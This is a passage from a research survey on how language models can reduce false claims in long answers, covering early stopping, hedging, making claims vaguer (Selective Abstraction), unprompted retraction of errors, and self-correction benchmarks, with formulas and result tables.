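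Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy can appear to fall as chains get longer. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the smaller model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points because easy problems finished early, leaving the hard ones. When the researchers followed the same chains over that range, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Comparing early and late claims across answers of different lengths can mislead in the same way, since only long biographies have a fortieth claim. Spataru and colleagues avoid this by comparing claims within the same biography, and Yang and colleagues by dividing every summary into fifths.

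Rules for ending a chain of reasoning early do not reliably reduce false statements either. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested such rules on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, two sets of questions about common falsehoods and hallucinations. Qwen3.5-4B got 56.9% right with full reasoning and 52.4% with none. Under six of the eight rules that required no retraining, it did worse than with no reasoning at all. Several rules helped another model, R1-Qwen3-8B, raising its accuracy from 54.0% to as much as 56.5%.

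### FrankenReport

*FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applies early stopping to long reports based on web research. The system plans a report as a list of sections and can write each one at three levels of effort. A Sketch uses mainly what the model already knows. A Verify draft adds one round of searching, and an Expand draft follows a long exchange in which one model asks questions and another searches for answers. The first sketches are ready after about 16 seconds and the Verify drafts after about 24. If a Sketch counts as zero effort, an Expand draft takes about four times the effort of a Verify draft.

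For each section, the system estimates how much better a later draft would be. If $Q$ is a measure of quality, $x$ the user's question, $g_i$ the plan for section $i$ and $y_i^{(s)}$ its draft at stage $s$, the expected value of moving on to stage $t$ is

$$\mathrm{EVC}_i^{(s \to t)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(x, y_i^{(t)}) - Q(x, y_i^{(s)}) \,\big|\, x, g_i, y_i^{(s)}\big]$$

The system continues with a section if the estimated gain justifies the extra computation. For example, a sketch about the musician Jimmy Zavala was worth expanding because it contained little beyond a statement that information was lacking, while one about the Sahara was already good enough. The system can also estimate the gain from going straight from Sketch to Expand, so it doesn't have to stop when the step in between offers little improvement.

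A Llama-3.1-8B model makes the estimates. Jiang and colleagues trained it on drafts from a collection covering 1,000 topics and about 17,000 sections. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written the drafts at all three levels. They then compared the trained model with four other ways of allocating a fixed budget. Two chose sections at random, one always improved the shortest draft, and one had GPT-5-mini score the drafts and improved the lowest-scoring one. On small budgets, the trained model achieved up to four times the improvement of random choice. With a tenth of the full budget, reports reached more than 90% of the coherence of full reports. Informativeness improved more gradually as the budget grew.

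These savings are estimated from typical delays, not from measured computation. The system also starts later stages before it has decided whether they are needed, which shortens the wait but wastes some work. In a study with 100 participants, people most often gave the Expand draft the top rating, though they preferred the Sketch for some sections.

Stopping FrankenReport early lowers its factual accuracy, whereas stopping a biography written from memory early raises it. The share of supported claims was 0.60 in Sketch drafts, 0.62 after Verify and 0.75 after Expand, even though the Expand drafts were more than twice as long. Accuracy rose with length because the extra text came with new evidence. On average, the Expand stage added almost twice as much accuracy per unit of cost as the Verify stage (0.15 for four units, against 0.02 for one).

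Gains in accuracy were also among the hardest to predict. Predictions made from the Sketch correlated with actual improvement at the Expand stage at 0.87 for organisation and 0.70 for coherence, but only 0.28 for factual accuracy. The model could hardly predict factual gains at all from the user's question alone. Poor organisation is visible in the draft itself, but a fluent false claim may look finished until a search contradicts it. A system that stops when a draft looks good enough may therefore skip the search that would have revealed the draft's errors.

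## Hedging a claim or making it less specific

A model that stops generating omits every later claim, true or false. If only one date in an otherwise sound paragraph is doubtful, the model can instead keep the date and express doubt about it, or replace it with a less specific statement that is more likely to be true.

### One birth year, four wordings

The invented biography of Marta Lindqvist gives her birth year as 1891. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to her being born in the 1890s and, given that decade, a probability of 0.30 to 1891, as in the earlier entropy example. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the year is right with probability $0.95 \times 0.30 \approx 0.29$.

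| Wording | Chance that the date is right | What the reader learns | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born in 1891" | 29% | A year, with no sign of doubt | Copy it, probably wrongly |
| "possibly born in 1891" | 29% | A year and a warning | Look the year up before using it |
| "born in the 1890s" | 95% | A ten-year range | Rely on the range, but not find the year |
| "I am not sure when she was born" | no date given | That the date is missing | Look for it elsewhere |

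A hedge such as "possibly in 1891" gives the model's best guess and marks it as uncertain, whereas "the 1890s" leaves out both the guess and any sign of doubt. An answer can also combine the two, as in "born in the 1890s, possibly in 1891".

With the payoffs used earlier, where a hedge earns 0.6 points if true and loses 1 if false, the hedged year loses about 0.54 points on average. If the decade also earns 0.6 when true but loses the full 4 when false, it gains $0.6 \times 0.95 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.37$ on average. Being vaguer works well here because the model is much more likely to be right about the decade than the year. Other claims, such as that a drug is safe in pregnancy, have no useful vaguer version, so when one is uncertain the model can only hedge it or leave it out.

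### Training a model to say it is unsure

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two failures in how models express doubt in long answers. In uncertainty suppression, the model states doubtful claims as fact. In uncertainty misalignment, it expresses doubt about things it knows. A model that hedged at random would avoid the first failure but not the second.

To build training data, they had a model answer questions such as "Introduce this person to me". GPT-4o then split each answer into claims, checked them against Wikipedia or web search results, and rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of ignorance. For example, "born on August 15, 1974" became "I am not sure when [the person] was born". If an answer has $|C_s|$ true claims and $|C_{ns}|$ false ones, the number rewritten is

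$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,|C_s|,\; |C_{ns}|\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest share of the new answer that may consist of such admissions. With $\alpha = 0.2$, 12 true claims and 8 false ones, GPT-4o rewrites three false claims and drops the other five. The improved answer then makes 12 plain statements and 3 admissions. GPT-4o also writes a deliberately bad version of the answer, which expresses doubt about true claims and states the false ones plainly.

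Training has two stages. First, the model learns to imitate the improved answers, which teaches it to express doubt at all. Second, it learns from pairs of answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The improved answer ranks above the original and the original above the bad version. For a question $q$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

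where $\pi_0$ is the model after the first stage, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may move from $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to $\pi_0$, and the rejected one less likely. A model that went through only the second stage did not learn to express doubt effectively.

The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Mistral-7B, a small open model. LongFact is the set of questions on many subjects that Obeso and colleagues also used.

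| Answers from Mistral-7B | Correct | Incorrect | Admissions of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original model | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| Biographies, after stage one | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| Biographies, after both stages | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact, original model | 28.4 | 4.6 | – |
| LongFact, after both stages | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

This is a clear improvement on biographies, where the model lost about 5 correct claims and 21 incorrect ones. On LongFact, it lost 6.6 correct claims and 2.5 incorrect ones. If the admissions have no value, the LongFact trade is worthwhile only when a false claim does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a true one does good.

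Yang and colleagues also turned each fact the model doubted into a short question, and counted the doubt as justified if the model answered wrongly. In biographies, 81% of the doubts were justified, but on LongFact only 55% were. Just instructing the model to express uncertainty produced vaguer statements, such as that it had no detailed information about someone's early life. These did little to prevent wrong dates elsewhere in the text.

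Unlike an ordinary hedge, LoGU's admissions leave out the model's guess. The reader learns that the birth date is missing, but not that the model's best guess was 1891.

### How often models flag what they don't know

Models are hard to compare when each can leave out the facts it would get wrong. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by largely the same team, therefore lists the facts that each answer must cover. One question, for example, requires an introduction to a film that includes its director, producer, cast, release date and running time. The benchmark has about 4,000 such questions on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and over 20,000 short questions about the individual facts.

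Before testing the long answers, the researchers asked the model each short question five times. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown to that model, and otherwise as known. They then computed five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Facts stated correctly, as a share of those stated without doubt |
| Uncertain accuracy | Unknown facts, as a share of those the model expressed doubt about |
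| Known-to-correct rate | Known facts stated correctly, as a share of all known facts |
| Unknown-to-uncertain rate | Unknown facts the model expressed doubt about, as a share of all unknown facts |
| Expression accuracy | Known facts stated correctly plus unknown facts doubted, as a share of all facts |

The models were prompted to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, but the best of the ten, a 2023 version of GPT-4, expressed doubt about only 6% of the facts it didn't know. The other nine did so for 0.8% to 4%. They correctly stated 79% to 96% of the facts they knew.

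Training on LoGU-style long answers raised Llama-3-8B's unknown-to-uncertain rate from 1% to 41%, but lowered its known-to-correct rate from 82% to 58%. Expression accuracy barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. These figures imply that about 62 of every 100 facts counted as known. Before training, the model stated 50 of those correctly and marked almost none of the 38 unknown facts as uncertain. Afterwards, it stated 35 known facts correctly and marked 16 unknown ones as uncertain, so the loss in correct statements roughly offset the gain in expressed uncertainty.

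The accuracy of the facts it still stated without hedging also fell, from 58.0% to 51.5%. LoGU had reported large gains on this measure. One likely reason is that UNCLE uses a fixed list of facts, so a model can't raise its score by leaving out the hard ones.

### Models from 2026

The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Some newer models are much better at declining short questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not get right. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

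Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or about two-thirds of those it didn't answer correctly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Current models can hold back when they don't know something, but the most accurate one still guesses often.

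Declining a short question is easier for a model than flagging one doubtful fact in a long answer. In UNCLE, Llama-3-8B with ten worked examples in its prompt expressed doubt about 86% of unknown facts when asked about them one at a time, but only 12.5% when it had to cover them in a paragraph. None of these studies repeats the long-answer test on a leading model from late 2026.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested unprompted hedging in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was a weak sign of error (AUC 0.56). The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

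Sadi and colleagues also removed the key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and only 6% of these guesses mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, hedging predicted errors no better than chance (AUC about 0.50) across 5,460 free-text answers from four models.

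Reasoning at length doesn't ensure that a model hedges when it should. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used another model to rate how decisively each reasoning step was worded, from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.68 on very hard expert questions, where its accuracy was 6%, and 0.67 on legal questions, where its accuracy was 76%. Prompts that had brought other models' wording closer to their internal confidence mostly failed on reasoning models.

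### Selective Abstraction

Making a claim less specific depends less on the model's choice of words, because software can pick the level of detail from a numerical score. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this Selective Abstraction. Their system works on a finished answer, which the model splits into claims, giving each one a confidence score. For every claim below a chosen threshold $\theta$, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with nothing at all, and scores those too. The software then keeps the most specific version that passes:

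$$j^* = \min\{\,j \ge 0 : \kappa(a^{(j)}) > \theta\,\}$$

Here $a^{(0)}$ is the original claim, $a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}, \dots$ are the vaguer versions in order, and $\kappa$ is the confidence score. Finally, the model joins the chosen versions into a fluent text. For Lindqvist's medal, the series might look like this, with invented scores:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| She won the Norrland Medal in 1934 | 0.35 |
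| She won the Norrland Medal | 0.50 |
| She won a medal for her work | 0.65 |
| She received recognition for her research | 0.88 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the answer includes the claim that she won a medal. At 0.85, it includes only the less specific claim that she received recognition, and above 0.88 it contains nothing on the subject.

To evaluate the result, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information the text had lost. They treat a claim as narrowing down a set. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all people and $\mathcal{E}_c$ the set of people for whom the claim would be true, the claim's information is

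$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}$$

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Because fewer people fit "born in London", it contains more information (0.39 units) than "born in England" (0.28). A claim that is true of everyone, such as "she was a person", contains none. Coverage is the total information in the edited answer divided by the total in the original, and risk is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

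Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. The area under the resulting risk-coverage curve summarises this trade-off, and a smaller area means fewer false claims for the same amount of information. Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered 183 biography prompts and 76 LongFact questions. An automated checker searched Wikipedia for support for each claim.

The most important baseline is deleting every claim below the threshold. Compared with that, Selective Abstraction reduced the area for GPT-5.2's biographies from 0.116 to 0.075, or by 35.6%, the largest improvement in the study. The average reduction across the five models was 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on LongFact.

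Much of this benefit comes from just rewriting doubtful claims. A simpler method, in which the model revises each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of versions, came within 7% to 8% of Selective Abstraction on average. On LongFact, asking GPT-5.2 to revise its whole answer gave almost the same risk at the same coverage, but this doesn't let the user choose a different balance between the two.

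A designer chooses the threshold using an acceptable share of false claims and a set of answers whose claims have been checked. For each claim, the method finds the lowest threshold at which the version it would keep is true. This is 0 for claims that are already true. If 75 of 100 claims are true as written and the target is 10% false, the threshold has to be high enough to fix or remove 15 of the 25 false ones.

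Goren and colleagues prove that the risk on new answers stays within a small margin of the target with high probability, if the new answers resemble the old ones. In 500 trials on each benchmark, the actual risk was close to the target, with some variation because the sets were small. Unlike the conformal filtering described earlier, their method controls the share of false claims rather than the chance that an answer contains any.

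### How many false claims have a true vaguer version?

A vaguer version of a claim helps only if it is true. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler system on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions. For each of the 11,705 claims, the system can keep the original, use one vaguer version or leave the claim out. A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its vaguer form. An omission scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1.

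The average score per claim was 0.607 with whole-answer refusal, 0.846 for the unedited answers, 0.902 when the system could only delete claims, and 0.913 when it could also make them vaguer. Allowing vaguer claims therefore added only 0.011 to the score from deletion alone.

In the published totals, the system kept about 10,824 claims unchanged, made 261 vaguer and omitted 620. When it could only delete claims, it kept 10,823, so the entire difference between the two settings came from the 261 vaguer claims, of which roughly 245 were supported. A selector with perfect information about which versions were supported could have used only about 253 vaguer claims. About 900 of the original claims were unsupported, but for the remaining 650 the vaguer version was unsupported too.

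Huang and colleagues' system has only one vaguer version of a claim to try before deleting it, so a longer series would probably keep more claims. GPT-5.4's drafts were also already 92% supported, which left little to repair. The advantage over deletion shrinks further as the penalty for errors rises, and it disappears when the penalty is about 9 instead of 1, because a few of the vaguer claims are wrong.

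### Choosing what to say before writing the answer

In calibration-aware generation, a model decides what to hedge before it writes the visible text. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) trains a model to reason as freely as before but label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable. In the same pass, the model writes a final answer that uses the reliable steps and leaves out or softens the rest.

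The training examples were created by checking the claims in each reasoning step against web search results. A step counted as reliable if the share of its claims that were supported reached a threshold. GPT-5 then edited the original answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step, without adding new information. The model learned to produce the reasoning, the reliability labels and the edited answer together. Smaller models went through a second stage, in which a larger trained model corrected their output token by token.

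The main score combines precision, $P$, with the number of supported claims, $S$. If a good answer should contain $K$ supported claims, then

$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Across five benchmarks, the first training stage raised the average score from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest gain was 12.9 points, for Llama's biographies. Training the models to abstain from doubtful questions lowered scores, to 44.2 for Qwen3-14B. Answers from the Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter. The measure penalises answers with fewer than $K$ supported claims but gives no extra credit for supported claims beyond $K$, so it doesn't fully account for what the shorter answers left out.

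The labels appear to control what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Training without the labels lowered Qwen3-14B's biography score from 54.7 to 48.1, and training with the labels but on unedited answers lowered it to 46.5.

### From a finished draft to live text

These methods act at different times:

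| Method | When it acts | What happens to a doubtful claim |
|---|---|---|
| LoGU | While the model writes | The model says it is unsure |
| Calibration-aware generation | After reasoning, before and during the answer | The model omits or softens it |
| Inline abstraction | While the model writes | The model writes a vaguer claim |
| Selective Abstraction | After the draft is finished | The software picks a vaguer version or nothing |
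| Huang and colleagues' system | After the draft is finished | The software picks one vaguer version or nothing |

Inline abstraction is the simplest way to make a model less specific as it writes: the prompt tells the model to match its level of detail to its confidence. Goren and colleagues tested it as a baseline against Selective Abstraction. At the same coverage, inline abstraction produced a higher share of false claims, by 12.0 percentage points on biographies and 9.6 on LongFact, though the difference for GPT-5.2 on LongFact was only 1.7 points. Putting a confidence threshold in the prompt did not give useful control over the balance between coverage and false claims.

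To use Selective Abstraction on live text, a system would have to hold back each claim and score it using only the text so far, as CROP does with steps. The published method scores all the claims of a finished answer in one prompt, so later sentences can influence the score of an earlier one. For each claim below the threshold, the system would also have to write and score vaguer versions while the reader waits. To improve fluency, it could rewrite only the sentence it was holding, not the whole answer as the published method does.

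The vaguer wording would also have to go into the prefix. If the reader sees "born in the 1890s" but the model continues from "born in 1891", the model may later write that Lindqvist won her medal in 1934 at the age of 43, which reveals the doubtful year. The model is less likely to write this if the prefix contains only the decade, but the designer then has to choose the threshold again, as with conformal filtering.

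### Boilerplate and empty claims

Hedges can become too uniform to be useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "I am 60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, although they favour hedging. They want hedges to reflect the model's confidence in each answer, so that "I am uncertain" means the model might well answer differently if asked again.

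They argue for hedging because abstaining discards many correct answers when the confidence signal is imperfect. In a simulation with a 25% error rate and a confidence score with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. Hedging lets the reader keep those answers with a warning attached, but it doesn't help with errors the model is sure of.

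Yona and colleagues also warn that training may teach a model only to sound uncertain. The model could learn to hedge whenever a name is rare, without using its own confidence. That rule might do quite well on biographies, where models make more errors about obscure people, but fail elsewhere. Luo and colleagues' label-switching test rules out one version of this worry by showing that their model's answers depend on its labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

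A model can also score well by being vague if the measure is poorly chosen. Goren and colleagues' measure gives no credit for an empty claim such as "Marta Lindqvist was a person", which precision would count in full, but it deducts little for milder vagueness. It treats "born in England" as keeping 70% of the information in "born in London", although "born in England" fits almost seven times as many people. Huang and colleagues' score gives every supported vaguer version the same 0.6, whether it narrows a date to a decade or only to a century.

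Neither score reflects what the reader needs. If half of 10,000 drugs are safe for children, the claim that a particular one is safe has only $\log 2/\log 10{,}000 \approx 0.08$ units of information, yet for a parent it may be the most important sentence in the answer. Goren and colleagues accept that medical and legal uses would need their own measures.

### How readers respond

Raters found LoGU's answers most helpful when $\alpha$, the limit on expressions of doubt, was 20%. At 60%, the answers were noticeably less helpful and less fluent. Raters said that the right amount of doubt showed them which important facts the model lacked, such as a birth date.

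Helpfulness ratings don't show whether readers make better decisions, and experiments that test this are harder to interpret. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers saw either confident answers or answers with hedges such as "I'm not sure". According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the hedges made readers less confident and less likely to accept the answers, without making their decisions more accurate. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, instead credit first-person hedging with reducing reliance on wrong answers. The disagreement matters because a hedge that makes people distrust right and wrong answers equally doesn't help them tell which are right.

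In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after seeing an AI response. The responses gave little or much supporting detail, in hedged, neutral or emphatic wording. Detailed, neutrally worded responses changed people's beliefs the most. About 19% of judgements moved against the AI's position, partly because people misread that position, and this was more likely when the AI hedged.

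The AI's factual answers in this experiment were always correct, though participants didn't know it, so anyone who moved away from a hedged factual answer moved away from the truth. LoGU's second training stage is meant to reduce this harm from misplaced doubt. The experiment can't measure the benefit of hedging wrong answers, because the AI gave no wrong factual answers.

Less is known about how readers respond to vaguer claims. Goren and colleagues report that human and AI judges generally preferred answers edited by Selective Abstraction to the originals, though how strongly depended on which model had written the answers. Yona and colleagues expect doubt to bother readers less when it applies to one date or one line of code instead of the whole answer.

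## When models retract false claims on their own

A model has to hedge a claim when it makes it. If it states a false claim without a hedge and the system can't erase text, the model can only correct the error within the answer by retracting the claim. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models do this unprompted and examined their activations to find out why they usually don't.

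### Continuing from a wrong answer

Yang and Jia used two sets of questions that models often get wrong. One, based on Wikidata, asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other names a little-known parent and asks for their famous child. They collected each model's wrong answers, started its reply with one of them, and let the model continue. After "Hillary Clinton", for example, the model might add that she was born in Chicago, or it might write a full stop.

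The researchers kept only errors the model could recognise, since it can't retract an error it has no means of recognising. When the wrong answer was Clinton, for example, they asked the model separately where she was born and what her profession was, and kept the answer only if the replies contradicted the conditions in the original question. They also included correct answers to measure how often the model retracted them. They used a larger model to label whether each continuation retracted the answer, and its labels matched human judgments on 77 of 80 examples. They counted a retraction even if no correct answer followed.

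Recall here is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision the share of its retractions that were justified:

| Model | Wikidata: recall | Wikidata: precision | Celebrities: recall | Celebrities: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models rarely retracted, but when they did, they were usually right to. On the celebrity examples, though, the precision figures for Qwen and Olmo are misleadingly high. Both models knew so few of the correct answers that over 80% of their test examples were wrong, so even random retractions would have had a precision of 88% for Qwen and 83% for Olmo. Olmo's precision of 88.2% also comes from only 17 retractions.

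A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, retracted 53% of its wrong Wikidata answers, and 91% of its retractions were of wrong answers. The wording of the question mattered about as much as model size. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, starting the question with "Can you name" instead of "Name" raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 46%, and ending the question with "Just name one" lowered it to 6%.

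### The model's momentary belief

When a model that can correctly state Clinton's birthplace doesn't retract a wrong answer, its activations might represent the answer as false, or they might represent it as true at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions. Half the answers were wrong, and none of the data involved retraction. They then applied the probes just after the answer in each test example.

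The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia call what the probes measure the model's momentary belief, which can differ from what the model says when asked separately. They therefore explain most missed retractions by proposing that the model momentarily "believes" its wrong answer. Some of this mismatch is likely in this test because the model had just produced the wrong answers itself. Unlike the probes, uncertainty measures predicted retraction barely better than chance on Llama's Wikidata answers, with an AUC of 0.52 for token entropy and 0.53 for disagreement among five sampled answers.

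To test whether this belief causes retraction, they changed it directly, a technique called steering. In each of several layers, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, which gave a direction $v$. They then shifted the activations $h$ at the last token of a new answer:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting $v$ pushes the belief towards "false", and all three models then retracted more than 70% of their answers on both sets of questions. Adding $v$ pushes the belief towards "true", and the models then retracted almost none.

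Steering shows that a model's belief about its answer controls whether it retracts that answer, but steering doesn't make retraction more accurate. On the Wikidata questions, steering Llama's belief towards "false" made it retract 93% of its wrong answers. The published precision implies that it also retracted about 87% of its correct ones.

### Stopping before the error shows

Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after it gives a name. Llama ended 74% of its Wikidata answers right after the name. Pushing the model's belief towards "false" cut this to 0.2%, and pushing it towards "true" raised it to 99%. When the model continues, it tends to add details such as a birthplace, which can reveal that the answer conflicts with the question.

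Adding the word "is" after the name, which forces the model to continue, raised Llama's recall from 26% to 57% without any steering, while precision fell from 90% to 83%. It made no difference on the celebrity questions, perhaps because a description of a famous person seldom mentions their parents. Early stopping can't be the only reason models fail to retract wrong answers, since Qwen stopped after only 0.3% of its Wikidata answers and still retracted just 11% of the wrong ones.

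Steering also worked with "is" in place, raising Llama's recall to 97%. To find out why, Yang and Jia copied parts of the steered model's activations into an unsteered one. Copying the attention weights, which determine how strongly later tokens draw on the answer, hardly changed recall (59%). Copying the value vectors, which carry the information those tokens receive, raised it to 98%. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the name it has just written.

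### The cost of retracting more often

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned the models to follow each correct answer with "is the correct answer" and each wrong one with "is not the correct answer". Llama's recall rose to 85% on Wikidata questions and 90% on celebrity questions. The original probes now matched the truth more closely, and the original steering directions still worked. Fine-tuning thus seems to have improved the belief itself as well as teaching the model a phrase, though they tested each model only on the kind of question it had trained on. (Prasad and colleagues trained retraction by reinforcement learning, as the next section describes.)

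One method steers the model without fine-tuning it. A separate probe, trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones, chooses the steering direction for each answer. With this method, Llama retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong.

Half the answers in this Wikidata test were wrong, which makes high precision easier to reach than in most real text. The table below, calculated from the published figures, shows how often Llama retracted correct answers and what its precision would be if only one answer in ten were wrong.

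| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikidata questions | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted | Precision, half wrong | Precision, one in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 3% | 90% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% | 78% | 28% |
| Steered according to a probe | 74% | 18% | 81% | 31% |
| Always steered towards "false" | 93% | 87% | 52% | 11% |

In the earlier payoff example, retracting a claim at the end of an answer was worthwhile only if the precision of retractions was above 40%. By that standard, fine-tuning is a large improvement when half the answers are wrong, but it is worse than never retracting when one in ten is wrong. The original model's rare retractions would still be worthwhile.

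### The same error in the user's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models treat an error in their own text with how they treat the same error in the user's. In a simple example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is. When "The answer is 3" stood at the start of the model's own reply, the model ended its turn. When the same sentence stood in the user's message, it replied that the answer was 2. The benchmark has 2,047 such errors, from simple slips like this one to mistakes in long solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

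$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the error in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's text}}$$

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the correct answer. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On school maths problems, the models recovered from 88% of errors in the user's text and 18% of those in their own. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%.

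This rules out lack of knowledge as the reason for many failures. But an error in the user's text also lets the model start a new reply, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the new reply from the effect of who wrote the error.

Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error raised accuracy on school maths from 18% to 80%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction, while the medians in two collections written by reasoning models are 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections shrank its blind spot by 76%. The model recovered from 36% of its own school maths errors, up from 2%, but its recovery rate for the user's errors fell from 65% to 56%. That fall also makes the blind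 spot look smaller.

### Recovering from altered reasoning

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a maths solution. Another model then planted a mistake, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping an operation, and the original model continued the solution. On school maths, the three smallest models reached the right answer about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% without the planted mistake. Llama-3.3-70B scored 43% and Qwen2.5-72B 42%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 89%, compared with 96% without the mistake.

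Silver and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary models correct themselves more often than earlier research suggested. That seems fair for the 70-billion-parameter models, but hardly for the small ones. Another reasoning model, QwQ, recovered 66% of the time when the altered text was originally its own and only 24% when it was another model's. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on text in a familiar style. A monitor that rewrites part of an answer in a different style might therefore weaken the model's own corrections.

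### Confidence markers

Some systems ask a model to state its confidence after every reasoning step and return to an earlier step when confidence drops. This works only if confidence drops at an error and low confidence leads the model to repair the error. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested both conditions on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step of a maths solution, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far, each as a percentage. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each solution, and agreed exactly with a human check in 28 of 30 cases. The analysis used problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, which gave 2,017 solutions with an error.

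The models' stated confidence was almost useless for detecting errors. At the first mistake, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated sound steps from those at or after an error with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

Theron then cut solutions off just after the wrong step, replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. To measure the harm from misplaced doubt, he did the same after correct steps, using only 95% and 10%.

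| Continuations that reached the right answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an error, marked 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| After an error, marked 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| After a correct step, marked 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| After a correct step, marked 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |
| Precision a monitor needs to break even | 36% | 56% | 67% | 45% |

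The last row follows from the others. For Llama, a low marker gains 10.2 points after an error and loses 13.0 after a correct step, so inserting one helps only if the share of flagged steps that are really wrong exceeds

$$\frac{13.0}{10.2 + 13.0} \approx 56\%$$

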